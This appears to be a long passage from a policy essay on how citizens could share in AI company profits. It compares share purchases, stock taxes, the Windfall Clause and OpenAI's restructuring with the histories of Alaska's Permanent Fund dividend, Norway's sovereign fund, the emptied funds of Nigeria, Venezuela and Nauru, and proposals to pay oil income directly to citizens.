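A government could buy shares on the market. If it already ran a deficit, as the United States does, it would have to borrow the money. Suppose it borrowed $7 trillion at 4 percent interest and the shares paid out 5 percent a year. It would receive $350 billion a year and owe $280 billion in interest, leaving $70 billion, or about $200 a person. If the interest rate were 5 percent, nothing would be left.

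Buying shares also captures only the AI rents that investors don't already expect. The share price reflects the profits they do expect, so the buyer gets an ordinary return unless AI turns out to be more profitable than that. A public purchase is therefore best understood as insurance against capital taking far more of national income than markets now predict. Nobody would have a grievance over the purchase, but a later government could sell the shares to reduce the national debt, and many voters would consider that prudent.

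A company that needs public money may sell shares to the government for less. In August 2025 the United States took a 9.9 percent stake in the chip maker Intel through the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises American chip manufacturing. Axios reports that Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 percent by July 2026, though chip stocks in general had also done very well. The government has also acquired holdings in US Steel, the chip maker GlobalFoundries and several rare-earth and quantum-computing companies.

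The Intel deal is a weak model for sharing AI income with citizens. Citizens receive no dividend from the stake, so they would lose no payment if the government sold it. The deal also depended on Intel's need for support, whereas the leading AI labs can raise very large sums privately. A government could still ask the labs for shares in return for things they need from it, such as electricity connections, land and public contracts. Weakening safety rules in exchange for shares would be a bad trade.

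### Pledges of future profits

The best-known attempt to settle the matter before anyone became rich is the Windfall Clause. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits, and do so before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits. The donation depends on how large a company's profits are compared with the output of the whole world economy, and works like income tax bands:

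| Profit as a share of world output | Portion of the profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, world output is $268 trillion in 2060 and one company makes a profit of $5 trillion. It donates nothing from the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2,412 billion and 20 percent of the remaining $2,320 billion. Its donation totals $488 billion a year, just under a tenth of the profit.

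Such a promise costs little when a company makes it, because the company will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the cost to a company in 2019 at $649 million, assuming a 1 percent chance of these profits and a 10 percent annual discount rate. Those assumptions actually give about $1 billion. A large technology company could still afford that, though it is more than twice what the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

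The low initial cost should also make the pledge lawful, because American courts judge directors' decisions by what was reasonable at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the pledge to stock options. Investors valued Facebook at $100 million in 2005. Later that year, the company gave its chief executive options that were reasonable pay at the time but eventually earned him over $5.3 billion.

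But this does nothing to make the company pay when the time comes, so the pledge has the same commitment problem as a ruler's promise to the poor. The company would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and it would save $488 billion a year by getting out of its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company might exploit loopholes, adjust its accounts or refuse to pay, and they doubt that the clause alone could deal with deliberate refusal.

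They also answer the objection that governments should simply tax the profits. They argue that a pledge needs only a few companies to agree, not a political majority, and that the money can go to people in any country. The Sanders bill would pay only Americans, so paying people in any country is an important advantage for everyone else.

No major AI company appears to have adopted the clause, but the idea is still part of a proposal for a Windfall Trust. The trust would hold such donations for all of humanity and pay the poorest people first, according to the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*.

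OpenAI's early structure came closest to a binding pledge. In 2019 the company capped what its investors could earn and assigned everything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, while it was still losing money, and gave the nonprofit an ordinary shareholding instead. Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, said the stake would exceed $100 billion. At the end of 2025 the nonprofit's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. The nonprofit made about $41 million in grants that year, or about $1 for every $4,000 it held.

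The nonprofit now owns something valuable, which is better than waiting for profits that may never come. But if AI becomes enormously profitable, the nonprofit will receive only its percentage, whereas the old arrangement would have given it everything above the limit. Members of the public had no share of their own under either arrangement, so they were in a poor position to resist the change.

### Size against consent

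A 50 percent stock tax would raise far more than any voluntary offer so far, but it would also create stronger opponents. If a later Congress cancelled the Treasury's shares, private owners would gain $7 trillion at the sponsor's valuation. If spending $10 billion on lobbying and campaigns raised the chance of repeal by one percentage point, the owners' expected gain would be $60 billion after that spending. The incentive would remain after the original owners sold their shares, because the buyers would gain just as much from repeal. A ruler could also offer to return the shares in exchange for the owners' support, which would make cancellation more attractive to the ruler than the saved dividends alone would.

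The large stake would also have more defenders. Few people would fight to keep $6 a year, but hundreds of millions would notice losing $1,000. In a working democracy, the voters would probably prevail, as they often have with pensions. If elections stopped mattering, a stake taken by law would be in more danger than one the companies had freely given, because its opponents would still have their money and the voters would have lost their main way to defend it.

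The tax would also face serious legal challenges. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. Courts do not normally treat a tax as a taking, but people usually pay taxes in money. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop without paying for it. Shareholders would surely argue that the same rule applies to stock. The government could reply that under the bill nobody hands over an existing share, though each owner's stake would still lose half its value. If the shareholders won, the government might owe them about $7 trillion and would in effect be buying the shares.

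Another legal challenge would concern whether the tax is a "direct" tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes among the states by population, which makes a national tax on property almost unworkable. Income taxes are exempt. The Sanders bill calls its tax an excise, meaning a tax on an activity, but the amount depends on how many shares a company has, not how much business it does. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether Congress can tax wealth.

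Winning these cases might create a problem for supporters of universal basic capital. If Congress can take half of a company's stock through an ordinary tax law, it can probably do the same to shares that citizens hold in their own names. A stake that the public bought or received as a gift would not set that precedent.

### Acting while citizens have leverage

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor should demand something permanent while they can still threaten the rich. Citizens may now be in the same position. The economy still depends on their work, their votes still decide who regulates AI, and at least one leading lab has seen reason to offer them shares. If AI replaces most workers, companies may have much less reason to offer anything. Shares would also cost more later if AI succeeds.

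Acting quickly has risks too. A 90-day deadline for splitting up some of the world's largest companies makes mistakes more likely, and a government could use up its political support on the wrong firms. Early action would put the shares in public hands while citizens are strong, but the shares would still need protection after citizens had become weak.

The most promising approach is probably a smaller stock tax that applies to every large AI company and keeps the Sanders bill's protection against dilution. On the earlier estimate, the public could capture a third of AI capital income by keeping the present corporate tax and owning about 22 percent of AI capital. A company with 100 shares would issue 28 new ones instead of 100, and its owners would lose 22 percent of the value of their holdings instead of half. The legal objections would remain, and at the sponsor's valuations the owners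 would still gain about $3 trillion from repeal. But more of them might accept the law, particularly if the alternative was a 50 percent tax, and each person would still receive around $450 a year, enough to notice if the payments stopped.

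## Holding the shares in a state fund: Alaska, Norway and funds that were emptied

Once the public has acquired shares in AI companies, the usual choice for holding them is a sovereign wealth fund. Governments have run such funds on oil, gas and phosphate money for half a century. A few are now among the largest investors in the world, while others hold almost nothing.

### How a fund works

Money enters a fund from a source named in law, such as a quarter of a state's oil royalties. The Sanders bill would put in newly issued stock instead. The principal is the money that the state puts in and intends to keep there. Its earnings are dividends, interest, rent and profits from selling assets. A payout rule determines how much can leave the fund each year. A manager, usually an agency with professional staff, chooses the investments within limits that legislators set.

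Payout rules differ mainly in how they handle a bad year. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska Celebrates the Permanent Fund's First 50 Years* (2026), Alaska withdraws 5 percent of its fund's average value over five years. Suppose a fund is worth $100 billion for four years and then loses 30 percent. Under a rule of 5 percent of current value, the payout would drop from $5 billion to $3.5 billion. Under Alaska's rule, it would drop only to $4.7 billion, because the five-year average would still be $94 billion. If the fund stayed at $70 billion, the payout would still fall to $3.5 billion, but it would take four more years.

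Supporters argue that state funds handle risk better than individuals can. A citizen who owns shares in one AI company could lose everything, and one who retires just after a crash is worse off than one who retired just before it. A fund can own thousands of companies and share gains and losses between generations. It can also hire professional investors cheaply because it is large. Norway's fund costs about 4 cents a year to run for every $100 it manages.

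The political argument, which matters more here, is that if a fund pays every citizen each year, citizens will notice when a politician tries to spend the money on something else and will vote against that politician. Jay Hammond, the governor who proposed Alaska's fund, hoped a dividend would protect it this way. Alaska has tested the idea for more than 40 years.

### Alaska's protected principal and unprotected dividend

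In 1976, shortly before oil began to flow through the trans-Alaska pipeline, Alaskans amended their constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. At least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties and similar income goes into it. Legislators can use the principal only for investments that produce income. Spending it would require another amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses and voter approval.

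The constitution protects the earnings much less, since they go into the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". An ordinary statute later created the dividend. The first version paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the US Supreme Court struck it down, and in 1982 every eligible resident received $1,000.

Since then, the formula has taken 21 percent of the fund's net income over five years and divided half of the result equally among residents. If the fund earned $20 billion over five years, $2.1 billion would go to dividends, or $3,360 for each of 625,000 people.

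In 1999, when oil income was low, the state asked Alaskans whether it should use some of the fund's earnings for public services. Under the plan, dividends would have risen above $1,700 and then dropped to about $1,340, according to Alaska Democrats. Governor Tony Knowles and most legislators supported it, Reuters reported in *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*, but 83.25 percent of voters said no, according to the Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Summary Report* (1999). Although the vote was only advisory and turnout was just 42 percent, the state kept paying the full formula dividend until 2015.

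### The veto of 2016

By 2016 oil prices had crashed and Alaska had spent most of its other savings. The legislature approved about $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker vetoed all but $695.65 million of this, so each Alaskan received $1,022 instead of about $2,000. The legislature did not override the veto, which would have required the votes of three-quarters of its members.

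Bill Wielechowski, a Democratic state senator, and two former legislators sued, arguing that the governor had nothing to veto because the dividend law made the payment automatic. The state supreme court unanimously disagreed. Justice Daniel Winfree based the opinion in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) on a constitutional rule against dedicating revenue, meaning reserving it for one purpose in advance. He did not address whether the dividend is good policy. The constitution's drafters in the 1950s wanted legislators to compare all the demands on public money every year.

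The 1976 amendment made an exception to this rule "as provided in section 15", the section that created the fund. Wielechowski argued that the exception covered all of section 15, including the words that allow a law to send earnings somewhere other than the general budget. The court read "provided" as "supplied", so the exception covers only the dedication that section 15 itself makes, which is the oil money going into the fund. The words about earnings would at most allow legislators to create further dedications, which the exception does not cover. The court also found almost no sign that legislators or voters in 1976 had meant to give up yearly control of the earnings.

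The dividend can therefore be paid only if the legislature votes each year to release the money (an appropriation), and the governor can reduce the amount. In Winfree's words, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

McGee (2020) criticizes the decision in *Did the Alaska Supreme Court Get it Right in its Decision*, arguing that "supplied" is not the ordinary meaning of "provided" in such a sentence. McGee had represented three Alaskans who supported Wielechowski's side in the case. He also says that no appropriation was required before 2016. If this means that legislators didn't make one, it is wrong, because they had made one every year since 1982, apparently as a precaution. But the court itself had described the transfers as automatic in a 1994 case, so Alaskans had some reason to think that the dividend was safer than it was, and nobody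 found out otherwise until a governor needed the money.

### What Alaskans have received since

The old formula is still in state law, but the state has not followed it since 2015. In 2022, when high oil prices raised state revenue, each resident received $3,284, including $662 of energy relief. In 2023, each received $1,312. The official amount for 2026 is $1,200, including $200 of energy relief, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

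The next table compares some of these payments with the formula. The 2024 estimate comes from *Alaska House votes down constitutional guarantee for Permanent Fund dividend* (Brooks, 2024), and the 2025 estimate comes from the Alaska Governor's Office. For 2026, the table uses the governor's proposal, as reported by Alaska Landmine (2026).

| Year | Formula or governor's proposal | Actual payment | Percentage paid |
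|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about $2,000 | $1,022 | 51% |
| 2024 | about $3,500 | $1,702 | 49% |
| 2025 | $3,892 | $1,000 | 26% |
| 2026 | $3,700 | $1,200 | 32% |

The promised dividend has nearly doubled since 2016, and legislators now pay a smaller share of it. We would expect this if breaking the promise does them about as much political harm as before but saves more money. The 2025 payment was the smallest ever after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

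The state also began to compete for the money. Before 2018 the legislature had never spent the fund's earnings on public services, but they now supply more than 60 percent of the revenue it can spend freely. Reducing the 2026 dividend from a proposed $3,700 to $1,200 saved $1.5 billion, which helped pay for school maintenance and vocational training. The budget passed the House by 21 votes to 19, according to KTOO's *Alaska lawmakers adjourn one session and begin another to mull tax breaks* (2026). A simple majority was enough to cut the dividend by two-thirds, whereas spending the principal would have required 27 votes in the House, 14 in the Senate and a referendum.

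### Attempts to put the dividend in the constitution

After the ruling, Wielechowski said that voters would certainly approve a constitutional dividend if legislators let them decide, but legislators have not. The Senate once voted 14 to 6 against removing an amendment from the committee holding it, according to the Juneau Empire's *Senate votes down amendment to protect the PFD in the Constitution*. The committee's chairman, John Coghill, did not want to give the dividend the same status as freedom of speech.

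In 2021 a disagreement over the dividend brought the state within a week of a government shutdown. A bipartisan working group then recommended constitutional protection, together with a new formula, a spending limit and new revenue. When the House voted on an amendment in April 2024, 22 members supported it and 18 opposed it, which left it five votes short of the required two-thirds majority. Opponents pointed out that the existing formula would create a deficit of more than $1.5 billion. Supporters replied that legislators could change the formula first, but neither side trusted the other to do its part.

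The most serious proposal so far is the Alaska Legislature's *Senate Joint Resolution No. 23* (2026), which Governor Mike Dunleavy requested. It would limit yearly withdrawals to 5 percent of the fund's average value and pay half of each withdrawal to residents "without appropriation". This would reverse the result of the Wielechowski case, because the governor would have no appropriation to veto. Each resident would get about $3,200 next year, according to KTOO's *Dunleavy introduces sales tax, new dividend formula and other pieces* (2026). The resolution was still in the Senate Finance Committee in late May.

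It also has a gap, because the legislature would decide how much to withdraw each year, up to a maximum of 5 percent. Legislators could reduce the dividend by withdrawing less, but public services would then lose the same amount. That protects the dividend quite well as long as the state needs the money for services. The protection would be much weaker if the government had another large source of income.

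Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who helped lead the 2021 working group, was elected governor in November 2026. He also wants to amend the constitution, and has said he would consider protecting the dividend as part of a wider compromise. Keithley, who campaigns for the dividend, warns in *The Friday column: The fiscal amendment* (2026) against an amendment that only merges the principal with the earnings account, because the state could then keep withdrawing money after a run of bad years, even if this used up what is now protected principal. Keithley would accept a dividend of half the withdrawals, which over the next decade would average about 29 percent less than the formula now in law.

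### How well voters defended it

Voters seem to have protected the fund much better than their own payments from it. The fund was worth $86.3 billion in February 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). Alaska's ordinary budget reserves, which paid no dividend, fell from about $16 billion in 2013 to less than $3 billion five years later, although the constitution required a three-quarters vote for many withdrawals from the largest of them. The same politicians and voters controlled both, which suggests that the dividend helped protect the fund. But the reserves existed to cover deficits, and the fund's principal had stronger legal protection, so the dividend can't explain the whole difference.

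Opinion polls help explain why the payments were easier to cut. *Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters* (Harstad, 2017), based on interviews with 1,004 voters, reported that the dividend had become a much bigger help to families since 1984. The Omidyar Network reports that 64 percent of Alaskans would rather pay higher state income taxes than end the dividend, up from 29 percent in the 1980s. However, politicians have mostly reduced the dividend rather than ended it. In a poll reported by The Cordova Times, 53 percent opposed a constitutional dividend if it required new taxes, and opinion was evenly split if it required spending cuts. The same people receive the dividend, send children to public schools and would pay the new taxes.

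Elections also suggest that politicians can now pay less than the formula requires without being voted out. Dunleavy won in 2018 after promising full dividends, but in eight years as governor he never got the legislature to pay one under the formula. In 2022 Alaskans could have called a convention to rewrite the constitution without the legislature, which some supporters of the dividend wanted. About 70 percent voted no, though many of them feared changes to other parts of the constitution. In 2026 Bernadette Wilson promised to restore the statutory dividend and received 28.1 percent of the vote, against 50.8 percent for Kreiss-Tomkins (Bickerton, 2026, *Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins Makes History With Alaska Victory*). It was a bad year for Republicans generally, so the result was not a vote on the dividend alone.

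Walker went further and proposed replacing the dividend with a single payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). According to a defence of the plan in the Juneau Independent, it would use about 7.5 percent of the fund and leave all later withdrawals for public services. It looks like a poor deal for residents, because at a 5 percent discount rate even $1,000 a year forever is worth $20,000, and the full formula dividend is worth more than $70,000. But someone who expects legislators to keep cutting the dividend might reasonably take the $10,000, so each broken promise lowers the price at which the state can buy out what remains of the dividend.

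Walker was not among the four candidates on the November ballot. Voters still seem to resist abolishing the dividend far more than reducing it, so a dividend that legislators can shrink gradually is much less protected than its popularity suggests.

### Norway's fund without a dividend

Norway has the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world but pays no personal dividend. Oil companies found the first big field in 1969. Parliament created the fund in 1990, and the first money went in in 1996. The fund, now called the Government Pension Fund Global, held about 20 trillion kroner in 2025. That is roughly $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, compared with about $117,000 for each resident in Alaska's fund.

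All of the Norwegian state's net income from oil and gas goes into its fund. Money leaves only when parliament transfers it to the national budget to cover the difference between spending and other revenue. The government therefore cannot appear to save while it borrows the same amount to pay its bills. Under a 2001 guideline, transfers should over time follow the fund's expected return after inflation. Parliament first put that return at 4 percent and lowered it to 3 percent in 2017. Governments can spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom.

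Three percent of the fund's 20 trillion kroner is 600 billion, enough to pay each of Norway's 5.6 million people about 107,000 kroner (more than $10,000) a year. Norwegians receive this money as public services and lower taxes instead. A ruler who wanted to take it from them would have to cut hospitals, schools or pensions, or raise taxes, because there is no dividend to cancel. People would notice large cuts, but they might not notice if the ruler slowly shifted the fund's money to things that benefited them less.

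The fund is managed within the central bank and invests only abroad. This prevents oil money from overheating a small economy and stops politicians from using the fund to rescue companies in their own districts. The manager publishes a list of every company it owns.

Norway's fund has weak legal protection. It rests on an ordinary law, and the spending guideline is not in that law, so a simple majority in parliament could discard both. The Progress Party opposed the guideline for years and wanted to spend more. But when it entered government in 2013, its leader became finance minister, stayed within the limit and later lowered it.

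The most likely explanation is that Norway had strong institutions long before it had oil. Its constitution dates from 1814, and by 1913 all men and women could vote. Parties expected to lose elections sometimes and did not want their opponents to be able to spend the money freely. Norwegians also kept paying high taxes, so voters had reason to watch the whole budget. Norway's fund covers roughly a quarter of government spending, and the state never depended on it as heavily as Alaska depends on its own fund. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax, so the dividend was the easiest place to find money after the oil crash.

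A country could copy Norway's rules fairly easily, but not the conditions that made governments follow them. Heavy AI automation could also remove one of those conditions, which is ample tax revenue from outside the fund. If most income comes from capital and wages no longer provide much tax, an AI fund might become the state's main source of money, and Norway would start to depend on its fund as Alaska does.

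### Funds that governments emptied

Nigeria created its Excess Crude Account in 2004. When oil sold for more than the price assumed in the budget, the extra money went into the account for use when prices fell. The account worked as intended at first and helped Nigeria through the financial crisis of 2008. But it had only about $2 billion left in 2015, even though oil had averaged over $100 a barrel from 2011 to 2013.

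| Fund | High point | Later balances |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, Excess Crude Account | about $20 billion in 2008 | under $4 billion in mid-2010, about $2 billion in 2015, under $1 million in late 2022 |
| Venezuela, macroeconomic stabilisation fund | about $7 billion in 2001 | about $700 million in 2003 |
| Nauru, phosphate trust | about A$1.3 billion in 1991 | about A$138 million in 2002 |

No law specifically governed the account. Nigeria's constitution requires the federal, state and local governments to share the country's oil revenue, so state governors argued that the account was illegal and demanded their part. Taking the money immediately was safer, even for a governor who wanted the country to save. Suppose 36 states have equal shares, and one governor leaves $36 million in the account. If the other governors later persuade the president to distribute it among all the states, the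 first governor's state gets back only $1 million.

Ordinary Nigerians received no payment from the account and could not easily see why money was withdrawn, so few had a reason to defend it. Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian, economists who wanted the government to pay oil income directly to citizens, had warned in 2003 that a government able to waste oil revenue could also raid a fund.

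Venezuela created its fund in 1998. The law required deposits whenever oil income was above a reference level, but it gave no one outside the government the power to enforce them. Hugo Chávez's government changed the rules, suspended deposits in 2001 and withdrew most of the balance during the political crisis that followed. Oil prices more than tripled over the next five years, but instead of refilling the fund, the government put large sums into a new one that the president controlled.

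Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, lost its money in a different way. The state saved income from phosphate mining in a trust, which also held money for the landowners. The trust bought hotels and office buildings overseas and even financed a musical in London that quickly failed. The government covered its deficits by borrowing against the assets, and in 2004 creditors took over its properties in Australia. Having a claim did not help the landowners much, because they had little information and no control over the managers. Nor did keeping the assets abroad, since the government could still sell or mortgage them. (Some funds give a foreign custodian the right to refuse, which is a stronger protection.)

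### Warning signs

A personal dividend does not neatly separate the funds that survived from those that failed. Norway never had one, and Nauru's landowners had claims of their own. Nor does a strong law, since Norway's is weaker than Alaska's. Norway and Alaska both had competitive elections, published accounts, and courts and officials that the government could not simply ignore. Five funds are too few to say which of these mattered most, and countries with good institutions probably create better funds in the first place. Still, trouble usually showed before the money was gone:

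- **Deposits stop or shrink.** Venezuela suspended them. The Canadian province of Alberta started a fund in the same year as Alaska and put in 30 percent of its resource revenue, then 15 percent from 1983 and nothing from 1987.
- The government borrows while the fund still looks healthy, as Nauru did. The fund's balance then says little about what the public really owns.
- Officials decide on withdrawals privately and explain them later, if at all.
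- The payout depends on a new decision every year, even though a formula remains in law.
- The ordinary budget comes to rely on the fund, so every dollar paid to citizens means a cut somewhere else or a new tax.

The last two describe Alaska, where the fund itself is financially sound. They would also apply to the Sanders fund from its first year, because Congress could spend the payout on public services, and the large federal deficit would give it a reason to cut the dividend.

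## Paying the income straight to citizens: the proposal for Nigeria

Alaska's legislature can cut the dividend because the money passes through the state budget before it reaches residents. Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian (2003), in *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse*, proposed that Nigeria keep its oil income out of the budget and pay all of it to citizens in equal shares. They argued that oil had ruined Nigeria by corrupting its government, and that the best remedy was to make the government rely on taxes, as it would have to without oil.

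### The evidence from 71 countries

In the 1990s Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found that countries rich in natural resources had grown about 1 percent a year more slowly than others, but they could not establish why. The three main explanations for this "resource curse" were that resource prices are unstable, that resource exports may push up the currency and hurt other industries, and that competition to capture easy money may damage institutions.

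Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian tested these explanations by first estimating how a country's exports in 1980 related to its rule-of-law score, which measures how well the country protects property and enforces its laws. They then estimated how that score related to growth in income per person between 1970 and 1998. Since growth can also improve institutions, they used the part of the score they could predict from how many people spoke English or another major European language. This method works only if language affects growth solely through institutions, which is debatable.

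| Relationship in the main estimate | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel and mineral exports (share of GDP) and rule of law | −2.59 | 0.48 |
| Food and farm exports (share of GDP) and rule of law | 0.54 | 1.20 |
| Rule of law and yearly growth | 1.22 | 0.50 |
| Fuel and mineral exports and yearly growth, with rule of law held constant | 2.79 | 1.69 |

As a rough guide, a coefficient needs to be about twice its standard error before we can be confident that it isn't zero. In the estimates for the rule of law, the coefficients for fuel and minerals meet this threshold, but those for food and farm products do not. This makes sense, because a ruler can seize the income from an oil field much more easily than the income from a million farms.

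Suppose one country's fuel and mineral exports are larger than another's by 10 percent of GDP. Its rule-of-law score would be about 0.26 lower, which would slow its growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. After 28 years its income per person would be about 8 percent lower. But the last row of the table suggests that the same exports might also raise growth directly by almost as much. That estimate is imprecise, and Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian accept that resources may do more good than harm overall. Their main claim is that resources do harm by weakening institutions, and that a country could keep more of the benefit if it prevented this harm.

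The damage seems to increase with dependence. Countries that got more than 20 percent of their export income from fuel and minerals scored 0.39 lower on the rule of law, and those above 80 percent scored 0.97 lower, although only ten countries were in that second group. The results held when the two economists used other measures of government quality or looked only at developing countries. They dropped an adjustment for Latin America because it made the estimates too imprecise to use.

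A more serious problem is that cause and effect may run the other way. A badly governed country may fail to develop other industries, so that oil makes up most of what little it exports. In *Oil to Cash*, Moss (2011) acknowledges that later research has raised this possibility, but considers it still generally accepted that oil money does harm where institutions are already weak.

### What went wrong in Nigeria

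Nigeria received about $350 billion from oil between 1965 and 2000, in 1995 prices and excluding the foreign oil companies' share. Income per person was no higher in 2000 than in 1965. The proportion of Nigerians living on less than a dollar a day rose from about 36 percent in 1970 to just under 70 percent in 2000.

Many economists blamed Dutch disease, named after the troubles of Dutch manufacturers when the Netherlands began to export natural gas. Large resource exports push up a country's exchange rate or domestic prices. Its other exports then become too expensive for foreign buyers, so farming and manufacturing shrink.

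Nigerian farming fell from 68 percent of the economy in 1965 to 35 percent in 1981, and output of cocoa, palm oil and rubber dropped by about three quarters between 1970 and 1981. Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian gave several reasons to doubt that oil income had caused this by raising the exchange rate and hurting other exporters, although Nigeria appeared to be a clear case. Manufacturing should have suffered too, but it grew because the government put oil money into it. The real exchange rate, which takes account of prices as well as the currency, had almost no relation to the oil price. It moved in exporters' favour for most of the 1980s and early 1990s, yet neither farming nor manufacturing made a lasting recovery.

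They found much stronger evidence of waste. Nigeria tripled its stock of buildings and machinery in the eight years to 1980, mostly with public money, but got very little from it. Factories used about 77 percent of their capacity in 1975 and about 35 percent by the 1990s. The government spent oil money on a huge steelworks at Ajaokuta that had not produced any commercial steel by 2003. Nigeria's rule-of-law score was 0.35 below what its other characteristics predicted, but this gap disappeared once the calculation included its fuel exports. So Nigeria's institutions were about as weak as we would expect in a country with that much oil.

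The evidence supports waste as the main cause, but it does not rule out some damage from Dutch disease. The two explanations also overlap, because officials kept the currency's official rate artificially high partly to profit from the black market. Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian were more cautious in the version they published in 2013. In its summary, they wrote only that waste and weak institutions "appear to have been responsible", and they no longer mentioned Dutch disease.

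### How the plan would work

Every eligible Nigerian would have a constitutional right to an equal share of the government's oil income. The government would pay out a growing part of the income over a transition period, and eventually all of it. It would then have to tax people and companies to run schools or build roads.

Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian preferred to pay only adults, so that parents would not have more children to get more money. They also considered paying only women, because other research had found that families do better when women have more power in the household. Nigeria had just issued voter cards, which could serve as proof of identity, and using them this way would also encourage people to register to vote. Payments would go into bank accounts once or twice a year, with cheques as a temporary alternative.

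Foreign oil companies would publish what they paid the government, and independent auditors would check the figures, so officials could not easily understate the amount due to citizens. A person who did not receive the money could sue. A missing payment of a known amount is easy to prove, whereas a Nigerian whose local clinic has no medicine can rarely prove that anyone owes the clinic medicine. Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian expected plenty of theft, but they thought the courts were among the few Nigerian institutions that worked.

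They estimated the payments in 2003 as follows. The last two rows adjust for Nigeria's lower prices (purchasing power parity, or PPP), which makes them comparable with American incomes.

| Yearly payment | Per person | Per adult, if only adults are paid |
|---|---|---|
| At market exchange rates | $140 | about $250 |
| PPP, production planned at the time | $425 | $760 |
| PPP, with full use of natural gas | over $750 | over $1,330 |

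(The $250 follows from their other figures. They describe the $140 as a payment to each household, but it must be per person, because they convert it directly into the $425.) The $425 was about 43 percent of average income. If foreign lenders cancelled Nigeria's debts, the payment could rise by another $100 per person, again in PPP terms. Lenders might be more willing to cancel the debts if the savings went to citizens rather than officials.

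They think a fund like Alaska's would not work in Nigeria because the government could raid it. Reformers who call for a strictly supervised fund have to explain who in Nigeria would supervise it. If the country wanted to save, it could pump less oil, since nobody can steal oil that is still underground. AI income can't be saved this way, because chips lose value even when idle.

The IMF (2014) raised two objections in its magazine. The first is that paying out the money could leave too little for public services. This is a real risk during the transition, when the government would lose its oil money before it had learned to collect taxes. The second is that a country that only wants a smaller government could probably get one more efficiently by cutting taxes. This applies much less to Nigeria, where most poor people pay little tax and would gain almost nothing from a cut.

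### Why rulers would agree

The plan would require those who profited from Nigeria's oil to give up the source of their wealth and power. Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian replied that a radical change might be easier than a gradual one. They argued that nearly every Nigerian resents corruption, so a simple promise of equal payments could attract more public support than a technical reform of the budget, and the elite might find it hard to resist. Their argument explains why voters would like the plan, but not how they would defeat people who controlled the army, the police and the money. Nigeria has not adopted the plan.

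Gillies (2010), in *Giving Money Away*, asked when a leader would choose such a plan. Leaders of oil states usually distribute money to the people who keep them in power, so they will pay everyone only when the support of the majority is worth more to them than the support of the elite. Gillies identified four situations in which this might happen:

- the income is new, or a new regime has taken over, so fewer people have become used to receiving the money
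- the majority decides who governs
- the country has just had a war, and the leader needs people to accept the peace
- the leader cares about being popular or well remembered

It also helps if the leader has few powerful rivals to pay off and the income is large. Even then it may not happen. Muammar Gaddafi had ruled Libya for almost 40 years when he announced in 2008 that he would give nearly all the oil money to the people, but he still backed down.

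AI income fits the first situation quite well, because no large group of officials depends on it yet. The main opponents would be the private owners of AI companies, rather than officials as in Nigeria.

Gillies also found that the size of the payment poses a dilemma. If Nigeria paid out 20 percent of its oil income, each person would get $28 and the government would keep $112 per person, so it would have little reason to start taxing anyone. The plan would change how the government behaves only if the government gave up most of the money, and leaders are least likely to agree to that. A small payment is politically realistic, but citizens might then care only about making it bigger. When Gillies suggested direct payments for the oil-producing Niger Delta, an official there laughed and replied, "you can't just run away from the corruption".

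### Taxing some of it back

Moss generalised the proposal under the name "Oil to Cash" at the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington. By then at least 45 countries had cash payment programmes, which together reached 110 million families, and many had produced good results. In Malawi, for example, payments increased school enrolment whether or not parents had to send their children to school to receive the money. Moss wanted new oil producers such as Ghana to pay everyone regularly and tax the payment like any other income.

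Devarajan, Ehrhart and colleagues (2011), in *Direct Redistribution, Taxation, and Accountability in Oil-Rich Economies*, built a model to explain why it might be worthwhile for a government to hand out oil money and then tax some of it back. The government in the model can spend its revenue on public services or steal it. Citizens can spend time and money on watching the government, and the more they do, the harder it is for the government to steal. But they don't know how much oil money there is, so they can't tell how much they would gain from watching.

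Paying out some of the money and then taxing it reduces this uncertainty, because people know exactly what they have paid in tax and the government has less hidden money left. If the government pays out 60 percent of the oil income, the variance (a standard measure of uncertainty) of what it keeps falls to 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, of its former level. This lower uncertainty gives citizens more reason to watch what the government does with the money.

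The tax must not be too high, though, because watching the government costs money and a heavy tax leaves people with less to spend on it. In the model's simulations, scrutiny rises until the tax rate reaches about 20 percent and then falls.

Devarajan and colleagues also compared up to 94 countries. Countries that collected an additional 10 percent of GDP in taxes scored about 0.5 points higher on a measure of how freely citizens could speak and choose their government, which runs from roughly −2.5 to 2.5. They calculated that the benefit would turn into a loss once taxes reached 49 percent of GDP, but this figure rests on a very imprecise estimate. The comparison also doesn't establish that higher taxes caused the higher scores, since people may be more willing to pay taxes to a government that already listens to them.

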